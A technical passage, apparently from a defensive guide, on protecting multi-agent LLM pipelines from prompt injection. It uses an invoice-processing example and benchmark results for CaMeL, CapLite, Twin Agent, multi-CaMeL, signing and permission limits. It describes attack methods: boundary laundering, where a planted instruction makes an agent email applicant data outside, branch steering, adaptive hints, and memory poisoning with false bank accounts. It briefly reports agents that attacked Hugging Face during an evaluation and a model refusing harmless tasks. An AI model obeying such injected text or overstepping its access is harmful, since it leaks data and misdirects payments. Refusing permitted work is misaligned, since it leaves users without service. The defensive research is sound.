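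Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in other defences. They tested eight, not including CaMeL, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Progent and Melon, which both act on the agent's tool calls, almost eliminated attacks that made the agent switch to an unauthorized tool. Neither did much against false information that made the agent take the wrong branch, because the agent was allowed to make the resulting tool call.

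The harm branch steering can do depends on what the program already contains. Foerster and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one false answer to send an agent to the wrong website. Diverting a bank transfer is harder because the program must already include a transfer, and the attacker has to falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the recipient and the position of the confirm button. This attack is impossible on the invoice pipeline's exception path, where the model has no payment tool.

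Someone should also review the conditions in each kind of program and consider what happens if a supplier controls the answer. In the program for email 4127, a false amount can at worst stop a note from being sent, as long as the ordinary checks still apply before payment. A condition that tests whether the buyer agreed to an increase could cost the company £900. This review is feasible for short programs. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged 3.7 branches, about half of which depended on a model's output. Its programs for computer use averaged 39.7 branches, of which 24.2 depended on a model's output.

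### What the protection costs

Foerster and colleagues counted the tokens used on 17 computer tasks, allowing the defended systems up to five attempts per task. They also tested Fides, a related design that calls the planner again for every action but hides the tool results from it.

| System | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total relative to no defence | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.80 million | 13,000 | 1 | Not counted, as the model ran locally |
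| CaMeL | 2.95 million | 456,000 | 1.88 | $5.40 |
| CaMeL with both extra checks | 10.93 million | 982,000 | 6.57 | $18.37 |
| Fides | 51.72 million | 1.87 million | 29.6 | $76.07 |

CaMeL used less than twice as many tokens in total, but it produced 35 times as many output tokens. Its planner has no access to the screen, so it has to write instructions in advance for every situation it can predict. Its programs averaged 213 lines, and about half the steps were fallbacks that didn't run. Fides used far more tokens because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

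Agents that plan without reading untrusted text complete fewer tasks, and the reduction is easy to underestimate. Foerster and colleagues report that their version of CaMeL retained up to 57% of the performance of larger models. This figure is based on 109 tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. The defended agent solved 57% of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% on the first attempt.

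With UI-TARS, a smaller model, the defended agent completed 29.0% of tasks and the undefended agent 24.4%, but the defended agent had three attempts at each task and the undefended agent had one. On first attempts alone, excluding the 30 tasks that the benchmark can't score, the defended agent completed 15.0% and the undefended agent 17.7%. Extra attempts help only when there is a way to identify which one succeeded, and they are a poor solution for irreversible actions.

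Small models have more trouble writing the programs. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested five defences on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. In four of the defences, the agent's own model writes something that software then enforces. In CapLite, their own design, code decides what to allow.

| Defence | What the agent's model writes | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
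|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy on which calls to allow | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned calls | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist for arguments | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A list of calls, which code checks against the request | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

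The defences that completed more tasks also let through hundreds of attacks. Xu and colleagues explain that a model's mistake in a policy can allow an attack, while a mistake in a CaMeL program usually stops the program from running, so the user's task fails but the attacker gains nothing. With one model, Granite-4.2-8B, CaMeL had no runnable program in 68% of cases. Repeated attempts to fix such programs also account for much of CaMeL's token use. If the invoice pipeline's 100 daily exceptions used tokens at the same rate as these tests, CaMeL would need about 9.4 million tokens a day and CapLite about 1.7 million.

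CapLite's planner receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It lists up to ten calls and leaves blanks for details it wasn't given. No later step can add a call that changes anything. Another part of the system looks up information with read-only tools, and a model fills each blank by choosing from values that code found in the results. Before each change, code checks the arguments that determine who or what it affects, such as the recipient, the amount or the web address. If any of these doesn't exactly match something in the user's request, the system asks the user to confirm it.

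Both restrictions were necessary. Xu and colleagues removed them one at a time in tests on eight of the models. Without the check against the request, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the planner could add changes after reading tool results, 53 succeeded. Even with both restrictions in place, an attacker can influence dates, the text of messages and the final answer to the user.

CapLite's zero comes mostly from one standard attack on one benchmark, although two attacks the researchers designed against it also failed. The exact-match rule is a better reason to trust it, because it works even if every model in the system follows the attacker's instructions. But the rule is a poor fit for the invoice pipeline. A clerk who asks the system to process email 4127 doesn't mention the buyer's address or the amount, so CapLite would ask for confirmation of each. CaMeL's policies can instead accept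 values from the company's own records.

The comparison may also understate CaMeL's performance for companies that can afford a capable model. Xu and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made writing programs harder. With Gemma-4-12B, which failed to produce a runnable program only 3% of the time, CaMeL completed 55.5% of tasks under attack and CapLite completed 42.0%. Unlike CapLite's lists, CaMeL's programs can repeat steps and choose between branches.

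### When the next step depends on what is read

The main objection to planning in advance is that many tasks don't allow it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences published up to October 2025 and concluded that 34 can't handle tasks in which the agent has to decide what to do based on what it finds. Software engineering is a common example, because a programmer has to read the bug report, run the code and look at the error before knowing which file to open.

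Some tasks of this kind are easier to plan than they appear, because a planner that can foresee the possible findings can write a branch for each. Wang and colleagues cite OSWorld as a source of context-dependent tasks, but Foerster and colleagues' agents completed many OSWorld tasks with programs they wrote before seeing the screen. Foerster and colleagues take this as evidence that such tasks depend less on what the agent sees than researchers had assumed.

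Their results also show that the approach works poorly when the planner can't predict how a website is laid out. One task was to browse the natural products database on a medical website. The route goes through a general page about medicines and then a list of categories, which a planner that has never seen the site is unlikely to predict. The researchers had to add general advice about exploring websites to the planner's instructions. A short request that says little about the starting point forces the planner to cover many more possibilities, which raises the cost and lowers the chance of success.

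In the invoice pipeline, a missing order number is easy to plan for because there can only be one matching order, several or none. A supplier's letter disputing six months of payments is harder to plan for because it might refer to credit notes, a previous agreement or another company's account, and each document could lead to another. A plan made without reading the letter could do little more than collect the supplier's records and pass them to a clerk.

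A system can also let a small amount of information reach the planner as it works. Fides normally hides all tool results, so its planner can't choose between branches. Foerster and colleagues relaxed this rule and let the planner see yes-or-no answers. They limited each run to 70 function calls and each stored value to five uses, because unlimited questions could eventually let the planner reconstruct the hidden text. If each call revealed one answer, the planner would receive at most 70 bits. That is slightly more than a 12-character invoice number can carry, but an attacker would find those bits much harder to use because the planner chooses the questions.

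### Short hints from an exploring agent

Twin Agent lets more information through. Hu and colleagues divide the work between two agents with almost the same instructions. The exploring agent reads the untrusted text but can't take any consequential action. The safe agent can act but never sees that text. At each step, the exploring agent looks at what the safe agent has done so far and may send it a short hint about what to do next. In their notation, the safe agent's action at step *t* is

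*A*ₜ = π( *T*, *H*ₜ, *I*ₜ ), with length(*H*ₜ) ≤ *b*

where π is the safe agent's model, *T* is the trusted information, *H*ₜ is the hint, *I*ₜ is the history of the safe agent's work and *b* is the limit on the hint's length. The limit was 200 characters on AgentDojo and 100 in the other tests.

The design relies on the observation that attackers usually need a long passage to persuade recent models, while a useful hint can be short. Another model also screens each hint for injections, and the safe agent is instructed to treat hints only as background information.

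| Test | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, Twin Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing (SWE-bench) | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| Office and personal tasks (AgentDojo) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance (DecodingTrust-Agent) | GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Customer records and finance (DecodingTrust-Agent) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

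The bug-fixing result is a good answer to the objection about planning. An agent that received no information from the bug report fixed none of the bugs, while Twin Agent did as well as the undefended agent at about twice the cost. However, utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7% in the part of AgentDojo that uses the messaging service Slack, a large loss that the averages obscure.

Because the attacks in the table were not designed to defeat Twin Agent, Hu and colleagues built an adaptive attack for the bug-fixing test. They used a model to write and refine hints that might persuade the safe agent to do something harmful, then added an instruction to the bug report telling the exploring agent to copy out one of them. The exploring agent followed the instruction every time when tested alone. In full runs, malicious hints got past the screening in 57 of 232 tasks, and the safe agent carried out the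 harmful action in 11 (4.7% of all tasks).

When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks succeeded. They attribute the earlier successes to chance, but a company's attackers can try as often as they like, so even an attack that rarely works is a risk.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Twin Agent has no formal guarantee. A 100-character limit leaves room for a complete instruction, as Willison's 29-character example of a dangerous file name shows. In Hu and colleagues' tests, longer limits improved utility but made attacks more successful. By contrast, CaMeL's control-flow guarantee holds even if an attacker controls every word that the quarantined model produces.

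Twin Agent could therefore help with the disputed payments in the invoice pipeline, as long as the safe agent can only search records and draft a reply for a clerk to review. A successful attack would then waste the clerk's time or produce a misleading draft.

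## Passing work between agents without turning data into instructions

Keeping untrusted text away from an agent's planning model protects only that agent. In a pipeline, agents also give each other tasks, usually in ordinary sentences. If a task includes text from a supplier, the next agent's planner reads that text as part of its instructions.

### Boundary laundering

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for this failure, in which untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when one agent passes it to another. Their example is the attack mentioned earlier on three agents that each ran CaMeL: an orchestrator, a database agent, and a notification agent that could send email and Slack messages. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the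 applicants' details to an outside address.

In simplified form, the orchestrator's program was:

```
records = database_agent("Get all the job applicant records.")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize: " + records)
notification_agent("Send Julie this summary on Slack: " + summary)
```

The orchestrator's privileged model wrote this program before any records arrived and never saw them. The problem is in the third line, which joins the summary to an instruction. The notification agent treats the whole string as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program with one call to message Julie and another to email the attacker.

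No agent broke its own rules. CaMeL protects an agent from what its tools return but not from its user's requests, and the notification agent's user was another agent.

The researchers ran the test without CaMeL's policies on tool calls. A policy that blocks recipients from untrusted sources would probably not have stopped the email, because the attacker's address had become a constant in the notification agent's own program, and such policies normally treat constants as trusted. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have stopped it.

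Data could also become instructions on the invoice pipeline's exception path. The program for email 4127 sends the buyer a note through a tool that only delivers the text. If a developer replaced that tool with an agent that also looks up addresses and chooses between email and Slack, the note would become part of the agent's instructions. The supplier could then influence what the agent does as well as what the buyer reads.

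### Why control-flow integrity does not compose

A security property composes if a system has it whenever all its parts do. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that control-flow integrity does not compose. They consider systems whose agents form a tree. The user talks only to the top agent, each agent calls those below it as tools, and each treats its caller as its user. They claim that if such a system has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, the system lacks control-flow integrity even if every agent has it.

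The proof depends on what they call a mild expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

1. For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
2. For any two of an agent's tools, some instruction makes the agent call the first and then call the second with arguments that depend on the first result. The two tools can be the same, and either can be another agent.

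In symbols, the second part says that some instruction produces the plan

*x* = *T*₁(*q*), then *T*₂(*f*(*x*))

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the tools, *q* is the input to the first and *f*(*x*) is an input that depends on its result.

Any agent with a tool that returns untrusted data has another agent above or below it, since the system has at least two agents. If the other agent is below, the first can be instructed to call the tool and pass the result down as part of a task. If the other agent is above, it can ask for the tool's result and then call the same agent again with that result in the new task. This second case would occur in the invoice pipeline if the orchestrator asked the reading agent for a report and then sent the report back with "Check this again:" in front. In both cases, an agent plans from untrusted text.

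The claim is about what a system allows, not how often an attack works. One possible unsafe instruction is enough to disprove a guarantee, even if it is never given. The proof therefore does not show that a particular pipeline is vulnerable on the requests it actually receives. If ordinary code orchestrates the pipeline and always runs the same program, developers can read that program to check whether it ever pastes a tool's result into an agent's task.

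The argument depends mostly on the second part of the assumption. That part is reasonable for agents that accept free text, since a user can always ask one agent to fetch a page and another to handle its contents, but it is much less reasonable for an agent that accepts only a few fixed commands.

### Whether fixed commands escape the claim

Suppose the notification agent accepts only the commands "send summary" and "send reminder", along with a staff number and a reference to a stored document. The orchestrator's program can still choose the command based on a tool's output. The notification agent's plan then depends on untrusted data, so the proof, taken literally, still applies.

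But Peters-Gill and colleagues allow this kind of dependence in their own secure design, where a program may choose between two prewritten instructions for an agent depending on what a tool returns. They count this as branch steering, not as a loss of control-flow integrity, because the trusted plan already contained both instructions. By the same standard, the claim doesn't apply to an agent with fixed commands, because an attacker may influence which command it receives but can't write a new one.

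This is true only if the agent chooses its actions from the command alone. If its planner also reads the fields, they may affect the plan in ways that nobody has listed. A number can't contain an instruction, but an amount of £999,999.99 might lead a model to conclude that the records are faulty and look for a way round them. It is safer to show the planner only the command and have the executor insert the fields when it calls the tools. If the agent is simple enough, code can replace the planner.

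Every field also has to be restricted, because a single optional notes field would let a program pass on a tool's result as text, which would make the assumption true again.

### Two channels in multi-CaMeL

Some tasks are too varied for a list of commands. For these, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which lets agents write instructions to each other in ordinary language but sends data separately. The call to the notification agent becomes:

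```
notification_agent(
    message = "Send Julie the attached summary on Slack.",
    variables = {"summary": summary}
)
```

The notification agent's privileged model reads only the message, and the executor fetches the summary when the program runs. An instruction hidden in the summary would reach Julie as text, but it couldn't add an email to the plan.

The executor refuses any call in which the message depends on a tool's output, because the orchestrator's model might paste a value into a message even if told to use the two channels properly. This rule also covers trusted tools, so even a buyer's name from the company's own database must be passed as a variable. The executor keeps each variable's provenance when it crosses to another agent, so a policy at the receiving end can check whether a bank account came from a supplier's email.

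This rule extends control-flow integrity to the whole system. The user's request determines the top agent's program, including the messages it can send. Each message determines the program of the agent that receives it, and so on down the tree. Untrusted data can still affect which branches run.

*SafeFlow* (2026) also tracks untrusted data across agents, but it uses a model to interpret the plan and reconstruct some of the context. It then applies fixed rules to those interpretations to determine what to block. Because the interpretations can differ between runs, it may allow a message in one run and block the same message in another. Multi-CaMeL's executor applies its rule in code, which is more predictable but depends on the code recording every dependency correctly.

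Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's executor, which they reuse, can currently miss a dependency that comes from a condition. For example, a program might set a message to "hold the invoice" and change it to "query the invoice" if an email contains a certain word. The executor may still label the message as trusted, even though the email affects it. The damage here is small because the planner wrote both messages, but a program that used many conditions to build a message piece by piece could give the email more influence over it.

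Multi-CaMeL also covers only agents that call each other in a tree. Agents that share a memory or a message queue need a similar rule for whatever they store. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how stored text can lose its untrusted label when an agent summarizes it, a trusted tool repeats it, or several copies appear to confirm each other. In the invoice pipeline, a supplier could send the same false bank account in three emails, and a model might treat the three records as corroboration. The paper proposes keeping the label on every copy and summary. Untrusted text can then justify a consequential action only if enough independent trusted parties confirm it or a user approves that specific action.

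### What multi-CaMeL prevents and what it costs

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to test multi-agent systems and called the result MultiAgentDojo. They kept AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals, added an orchestrator, and divided the tools in each of the four settings among two to four sub-agents. The office setting, for instance, has separate agents for email, the calendar and files. They ran five models on 949 attacked tasks each.

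Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average. Most of the successes came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). When each agent ran CaMeL separately, the average was 0.2%, or nine successful attacks out of 4,745. All nine were cases of boundary laundering. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded.

The low rate for separate CaMeL agents reflects how often a program in this benchmark happened to paste hostile text into another agent's task, not how hard boundary laundering is. In one of the nine cases, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites, and the orchestrator's program pasted a whole web page into its request to the Slack agent. An attacker who knows that a pipeline regularly makes such a request can target it.

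The benchmark also can't show whether the strongest models need the extra protection, because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence. The researchers warn against reading this as general immunity, since adaptive attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition.

They measured utility on MultiAgentDojo without attacks and on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They excluded 29 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks because the necessary data was missing.

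| Model | AssetOpsBench, no defence | Separate CaMeL agents | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no defence | Separate CaMeL agents | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
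| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Most of the utility loss comes from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, running CaMeL in each agent reduced utility by 21.6 points on average, and adding the second channel reduced it by another 3.2. The researchers describe this extra loss as modest, which is fair for AssetOpsBench as a whole, but GPT-4.1 lost a further 16 points there, and the average extra loss on MultiAgentDojo was 8.7 points. Claude Fable 5's scores on MultiAgentDojo are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without a defense and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

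Besides the usual failures of planning in advance, some runs went wrong because a sub-agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period. The orchestrator's program then continued as if the data were correct. In the invoice pipeline, a matching agent might similarly fail to find May's order and return April's.

A run can also count as successful and still produce a poor result. In the multi-CaMeL run the researchers present for the website task, the orchestrator's planner wrote the feedback before any agent had opened the sites. It praised the first site's clean design and the second's engaging posts, but the first site's text was just one line and an email address. The researchers count the task as completed, but a user who wanted an honest opinion would disagree.

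### Fourteen attacks and four defences

Multi-CaMeL requires developers to rebuild every agent around a planner that writes programs. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy tested defences that a company could add to an existing pipeline. Their system analyses financial documents with six agents: an orchestrator and one each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They defined 14 attack vectors in four categories and wrote 50 hostile texts (payloads) for each vector. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its role.

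The first category contains three attacks through user input, such as text that imitates a system message. The second has four attacks through tool outputs, including poisoned documents, which had the highest success rate of all the attacks at 48%. The third has four attacks through messages between agents. In one of these, an agent produces so much text that the receiver's system prompt no longer fits in its context. The last category has three attacks on the orchestrator's coordination, such as preventing it from ending a compromised job.

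Paul and Nandy then tested four defences, separately and together. Signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of earlier contributors to each message. Sanitising checks each message's structure and length and uses a classifier to look for instructions. With limited tools, each agent has only the tools its role requires. Anomaly detection looks for unusual communication patterns. The baseline in the table used only warnings in the agents' system prompts.

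| Route of attack | Vectors | Baseline | Signing | Sanitising | Limited tools | Anomaly detection | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

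Paul and Nandy ran each vector on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest of the three rates, so the baseline rates are not typical of any one model. On the other hand, they revised their payloads to get past the system prompts, not the four defences, so an attacker who knew about the defences might do better against them.

The headline result is a fall in overall success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The first number is consistent with the separate categories, but the second is not. Weighting each category by its number of vectors gives

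(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2%

so the defences did better than the headline if the category figures are right. There is some reason to doubt those figures too. Four vectors with 50 payloads each make 200 attempts, so the rate for messages between agents should be a multiple of 0.5%, and neither 2.8% nor 1.2% is. The defence tests may have used a different number of attempts, but Paul and Nandy do not give one.

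The table supports using several defences, because none of them works well against every route. It is weaker evidence of how much any one defence contributes, especially for signing.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code calculated from a message and a secret key. It lets the receiver check that someone with the key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. Signing therefore stops an outsider from inserting a false message between two agents or altering a real one.

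Paul and Nandy argue that signing prevents injections between agents because injected text can't forge a signature. But the attacker in their threat model, who controls only the content that agents read, doesn't need to forge one. If that content deceives an agent, the agent will repeat the injected instruction in its own report, and its software will sign the report with a genuine key. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) calls this a hijacked authorized agent, one that holds valid credentials while serving an attacker.

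This makes the fall from 31% to 2.8% hard to explain. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents three of the four attacks in the category. The one they leave out, which fills the receiver's context, succeeded 28% of the time. If signing had no effect on it and stopped the other three completely, the average would still be 7%. Sanitising includes a length limit meant to prevent this attack, yet the rate for the category stayed at 31%. The signing result could be explained if the tests inserted unsigned messages directly into the channel. Agents may also have rejected messages whose record of contributors included an outside source, but in the invoice pipeline that would mean rejecting almost everything.

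Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested signing more directly in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. In their system, one agent researches a request, another reviews it, and an executor changes a store of emails if the reviewer approves. The executor can require a signed approval valid for one task and one use, and can also check the action against a written policy. The researchers replaced the reviewer with a compromised routine that had the signing key and approved everything, then ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

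All 24 unsafe actions went ahead both with no defence and with signed approvals alone. The researchers note that a signature establishes where an approval came from, not whether the action is permitted. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action, and adding signatures to it did not change the result.

The outcome follows from the design, since a reviewer that approves everything and can sign will always produce a valid signature, and each condition was run only once. But the same reasoning applies to a reviewer that still works for the company and has been deceived. The policy check works because it doesn't rely on the reviewer's judgment. Safin and colleagues first used a policy based on the same labels that graded the test, then repeated the attacks with a separately written list of permitted actions and again saw no unsafe actions.

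*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) makes a better case for signatures by having them cover more. Each prompt carries the original request, the prompt it came from and the user's policy, and the signature binds them together. If a hostile document leads an agent to write a harmful prompt for the next agent, the signature is still genuine, but the system can reject the prompt for violating the policy. The signature is meant to stop anyone from removing or changing the policy on the way.

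In the invoice pipeline, signing is worth adding if agents run on different machines or belong to different companies. Paul and Nandy measured a delay of only 3 milliseconds per message. If all the agents run inside the company's own software, that software can already identify which agent sent each message, so a signature adds little.

### Removing hostile text or replacing it

Sanitising deals with a message's content rather than its sender. The simplest kind removes or blocks text that looks like an instruction. Paul and Nandy's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, a job with 15 messages has a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. The first version of the invoice pipeline, at 6,000 reports a day, would produce about 138 false alarms a day.

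A filter can also change how later agents behave. In a second attack, Safin and colleagues planted a false approval in a document. It never led their reviewing agent to approve an unsafe task, but it caused the agent to block 49% of legitimate ones. The researchers then added a filter, a model that removed such claims before the review. Wrongly blocked tasks fell to 7%, but the reviewer now approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks because the filter had removed an obvious forgery that had served as a warning. The executor's policy check still stopped those actions, and the researchers treat the filter as a way to keep the system useful, not as a security boundary.

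Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* that detection favours the attacker, who needs to find only one wording that the detector misses. They propose passing on only what the task requires, so that no component has to recognize hostile content.

One system was built for a personal assistant that negotiates with outside companies' agents about travel, property and insurance. A model first converts each incoming message into fields such as room type and price per night. Code then discards any field that isn't in the specification and checks every value against a permitted list, type or range. Names that can't be on a list, such as hotel names, become labels such as "hotel_3", and the software restores the real names in outgoing messages. A hostile message may take over the converting model, but the model's output still has to pass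 the checks in code.

On the travel tasks with GPT-5, this conversion reduced the success rate of attempts to manipulate the assistant from 55.3% to 1.1%. The assistant covered 94.5% of the required parts of its tasks, compared with 95.4% without the conversion, a difference within the margin of error. The result is encouraging because travel planning involves real negotiation and the outside agent could adapt its messages over several turns. However, each domain needed 112 to 217 fields, which a model had to derive from earlier conversations.

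### A message format for the invoice pipeline

The invoice pipeline needs far fewer fields because its agents do fewer things. On the exception path, every message can consist of a command and a set of values that code checks before the next agent receives them.

| Part of the message | Permitted content | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Find order, compare, draft question or hold | The program written from the clerk's request |
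| Email | The number of the stored email | Software |
| Supplier | A position in the supplier register, from 1 to 2,000 | The reading model |
| Amount | A whole number of pence below £1 million | The reading model |
| Order | Eight digits that match an order from that supplier, or none | The reading model or a database search |
| Account matches the register | True or false | Code |
| Discrepancy | None, amount differs, no order or several orders | Code |
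| Status | Done, not found, file unreadable or service unavailable | The software that runs the agent |
| Supplier's text | A reference to the stored text, never the text itself | Software |
| Origin of each value | Clerk, company record or supplier | Software |

If a message contains an unknown command, an extra field or a value outside the permitted range, the receiving software rejects it and sends the email to manual review with a numbered error code. The error report must not quote the rejected value, or the check would become a way to pass on text.

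The status field guards against fake error messages like those of Triedman and colleagues. If an attachment contains a fake message that the order database is unavailable, the reading model might treat it as real but has no field in which to report it. Only the software that tried to reach the database can set the status to "service unavailable", and the list of commands doesn't include a payment.

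A reply should also repeat the supplier and order that the agent searched for. Code can compare them with the request and reject the reply if they differ. This catches a matching agent that returns April's order instead of May's, whether it made a mistake or followed an injected instruction.

The hardest information to fit into this format is a supplier's explanation, such as the claim that the buyer agreed to an extra £900. Jacob and colleagues handled a similar problem in their bug-fixing agent. A planner that had not seen the bug report wrote three repair plans. A second model, which had read the report, returned only the number of the best plan. For email 4127, a model could use the amounts and the order to write three questions for the buyer, such as whether they agreed to a higher price, ordered more items or asked for faster delivery. The quarantined model would read the supplier's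 letter and choose 1, 2 or 3, or 0 if none fitted. The buyer would then receive a question that contains none of the supplier's words.

A supplier can still make the model choose the wrong question by lying about the reason for the increase. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* treats the integrity of instructions, data flow and judgement as separate requirements. The fixed commands protect the instructions, and the recorded origins let software control where data goes. Neither stops a false statement from misleading the model's judgement, so the buyer has to decide whether the company pays the extra £900.

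The first version of the format will probably miss some cases. Jacob and colleagues had to do considerable testing to find suitable fields for bug reports. The company can count how often the quarantined model answers 0 and have a clerk read those emails. If many of them concern damaged goods, the developers should add a question about damage rather than a free-text field.

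## Limiting what each agent may do

A strict message format keeps a supplier's instructions out of the next agent's task, but a field may carry more than its developers expected. The company should therefore also decide what each agent could do if an attacker took it over completely.

Under least privilege, each component has only the permissions its job requires. This is meant to limit what an attacker gains from a hijack. It does little to make hijacks rarer, and most attacks still worked in Paul and Nandy's tests when limited tools were the only defence.

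### Permissions the model can't change

A system prompt can forbid an agent to make payments, but a hijacked model can ignore it, so ordinary software has to check each tool call and refuse any outside the agent's role. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi et al., 2026) argues that an agent can't reliably block its own leaks, because it would be enforcing the limits on itself.

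Tran and colleagues propose pairing each agent with a sidecar, a separate program that all its messages and tool calls must pass through. The sidecar can allow an action, remove sensitive parts, refuse it or ask a person. An agent starts with no permissions and receives a few for each task, which the company can revoke. Each permission names a destination, a type of data and a purpose. The design is untested. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that simple connection rules can keep an agent from contacting an unapproved address but can't stop it from sending too much information to an approved one.

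An agent's permissions usually come from a credential, such as a password or a digital token, that other systems accept as proof of what it may do. The software around the model should hold the credential, because an attacker can trick a model into repeating a password it has read. A credential can also be limited to a single task. When the planning model works on email 4127, its credential could allow a search of the orders and one message to a buyer, then expire. An attacker who took over that run couldn't use the credential to interfere with email 4128.

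These limits are useful even without an outside attacker. OpenAI tells companies that authorization controls must keep working when agents are mistaken or misaligned. In an August 2026 technical report, it found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation, with no outsider directing them.

### A permission table for the invoice pipeline

Suppose the first version of the pipeline runs all seven models under one company account, which can read the mailbox, edit records, send email and release payments. Only the prompts restrict each model to its role. An attacker who hijacks the router, whose job is to pick a queue, could pay a fake invoice, email the order database to a competitor, or replace the bank accounts of all 2,000 suppliers. An attacker who hijacks any of the other six models could do the same.

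The redesigned pipeline gives each component its own credential.

| Component | What it may read | What it may change or send | Worst result if it is hijacked or faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting code | The mailbox and approved download addresses | Add files to storage | Missing or unwanted files |
| Routing model | One email | Name one of eight queues | One email in the wrong queue |
| Reading model | One email and its attachments | Fill in the fixed fields | False values for one invoice, which code then checks |
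| Matching code | The fields, orders, delivery records and supplier register | Record a match or a discrepancy | False matches |
| Planning model for exceptions | The clerk's request and the fixed fields | Search orders, hold an invoice, send a buyer a prepared question | A needless hold or a misleading question |
| Quarantined model for exceptions | One email and its attachments | Fill in the fields or choose a question by number | The wrong question |
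| Payment code | Match results and the supplier register | Pay a matched order once, to the registered account, up to £10,000 | Wrong payments to registered suppliers |
| Logging code | The result of each step | Add log entries | False or missing entries |

No component can edit the supplier register, so only staff can change a supplier's bank account. An attacker who controls the router can now only misplace an email.

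The most dangerous permissions now belong to the matching and payment code. This code doesn't follow instructions written in emails, but a programming error or a stolen credential could still cause losses. The company could ask its bank to enforce the £10,000 limit and the list of accounts as well, so that both would still apply if the company's own software had an error.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

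A permission that is harmless on its own can be dangerous in combination with others. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to fetch the private data and send it to them. In his example, a set of tools for the code-hosting site GitHub let an agent read public reports that anyone can file, access private projects and publish proposed changes, which was enough to leak the private code.

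Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of such attacks, and he tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities together.

The trifecta describes the theft of data. An attacker who wants a false invoice paid doesn't need any data to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which draws on Willison's idea, covers this case too. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

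- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A session here lasts as long as the agent keeps the same context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to validate them.

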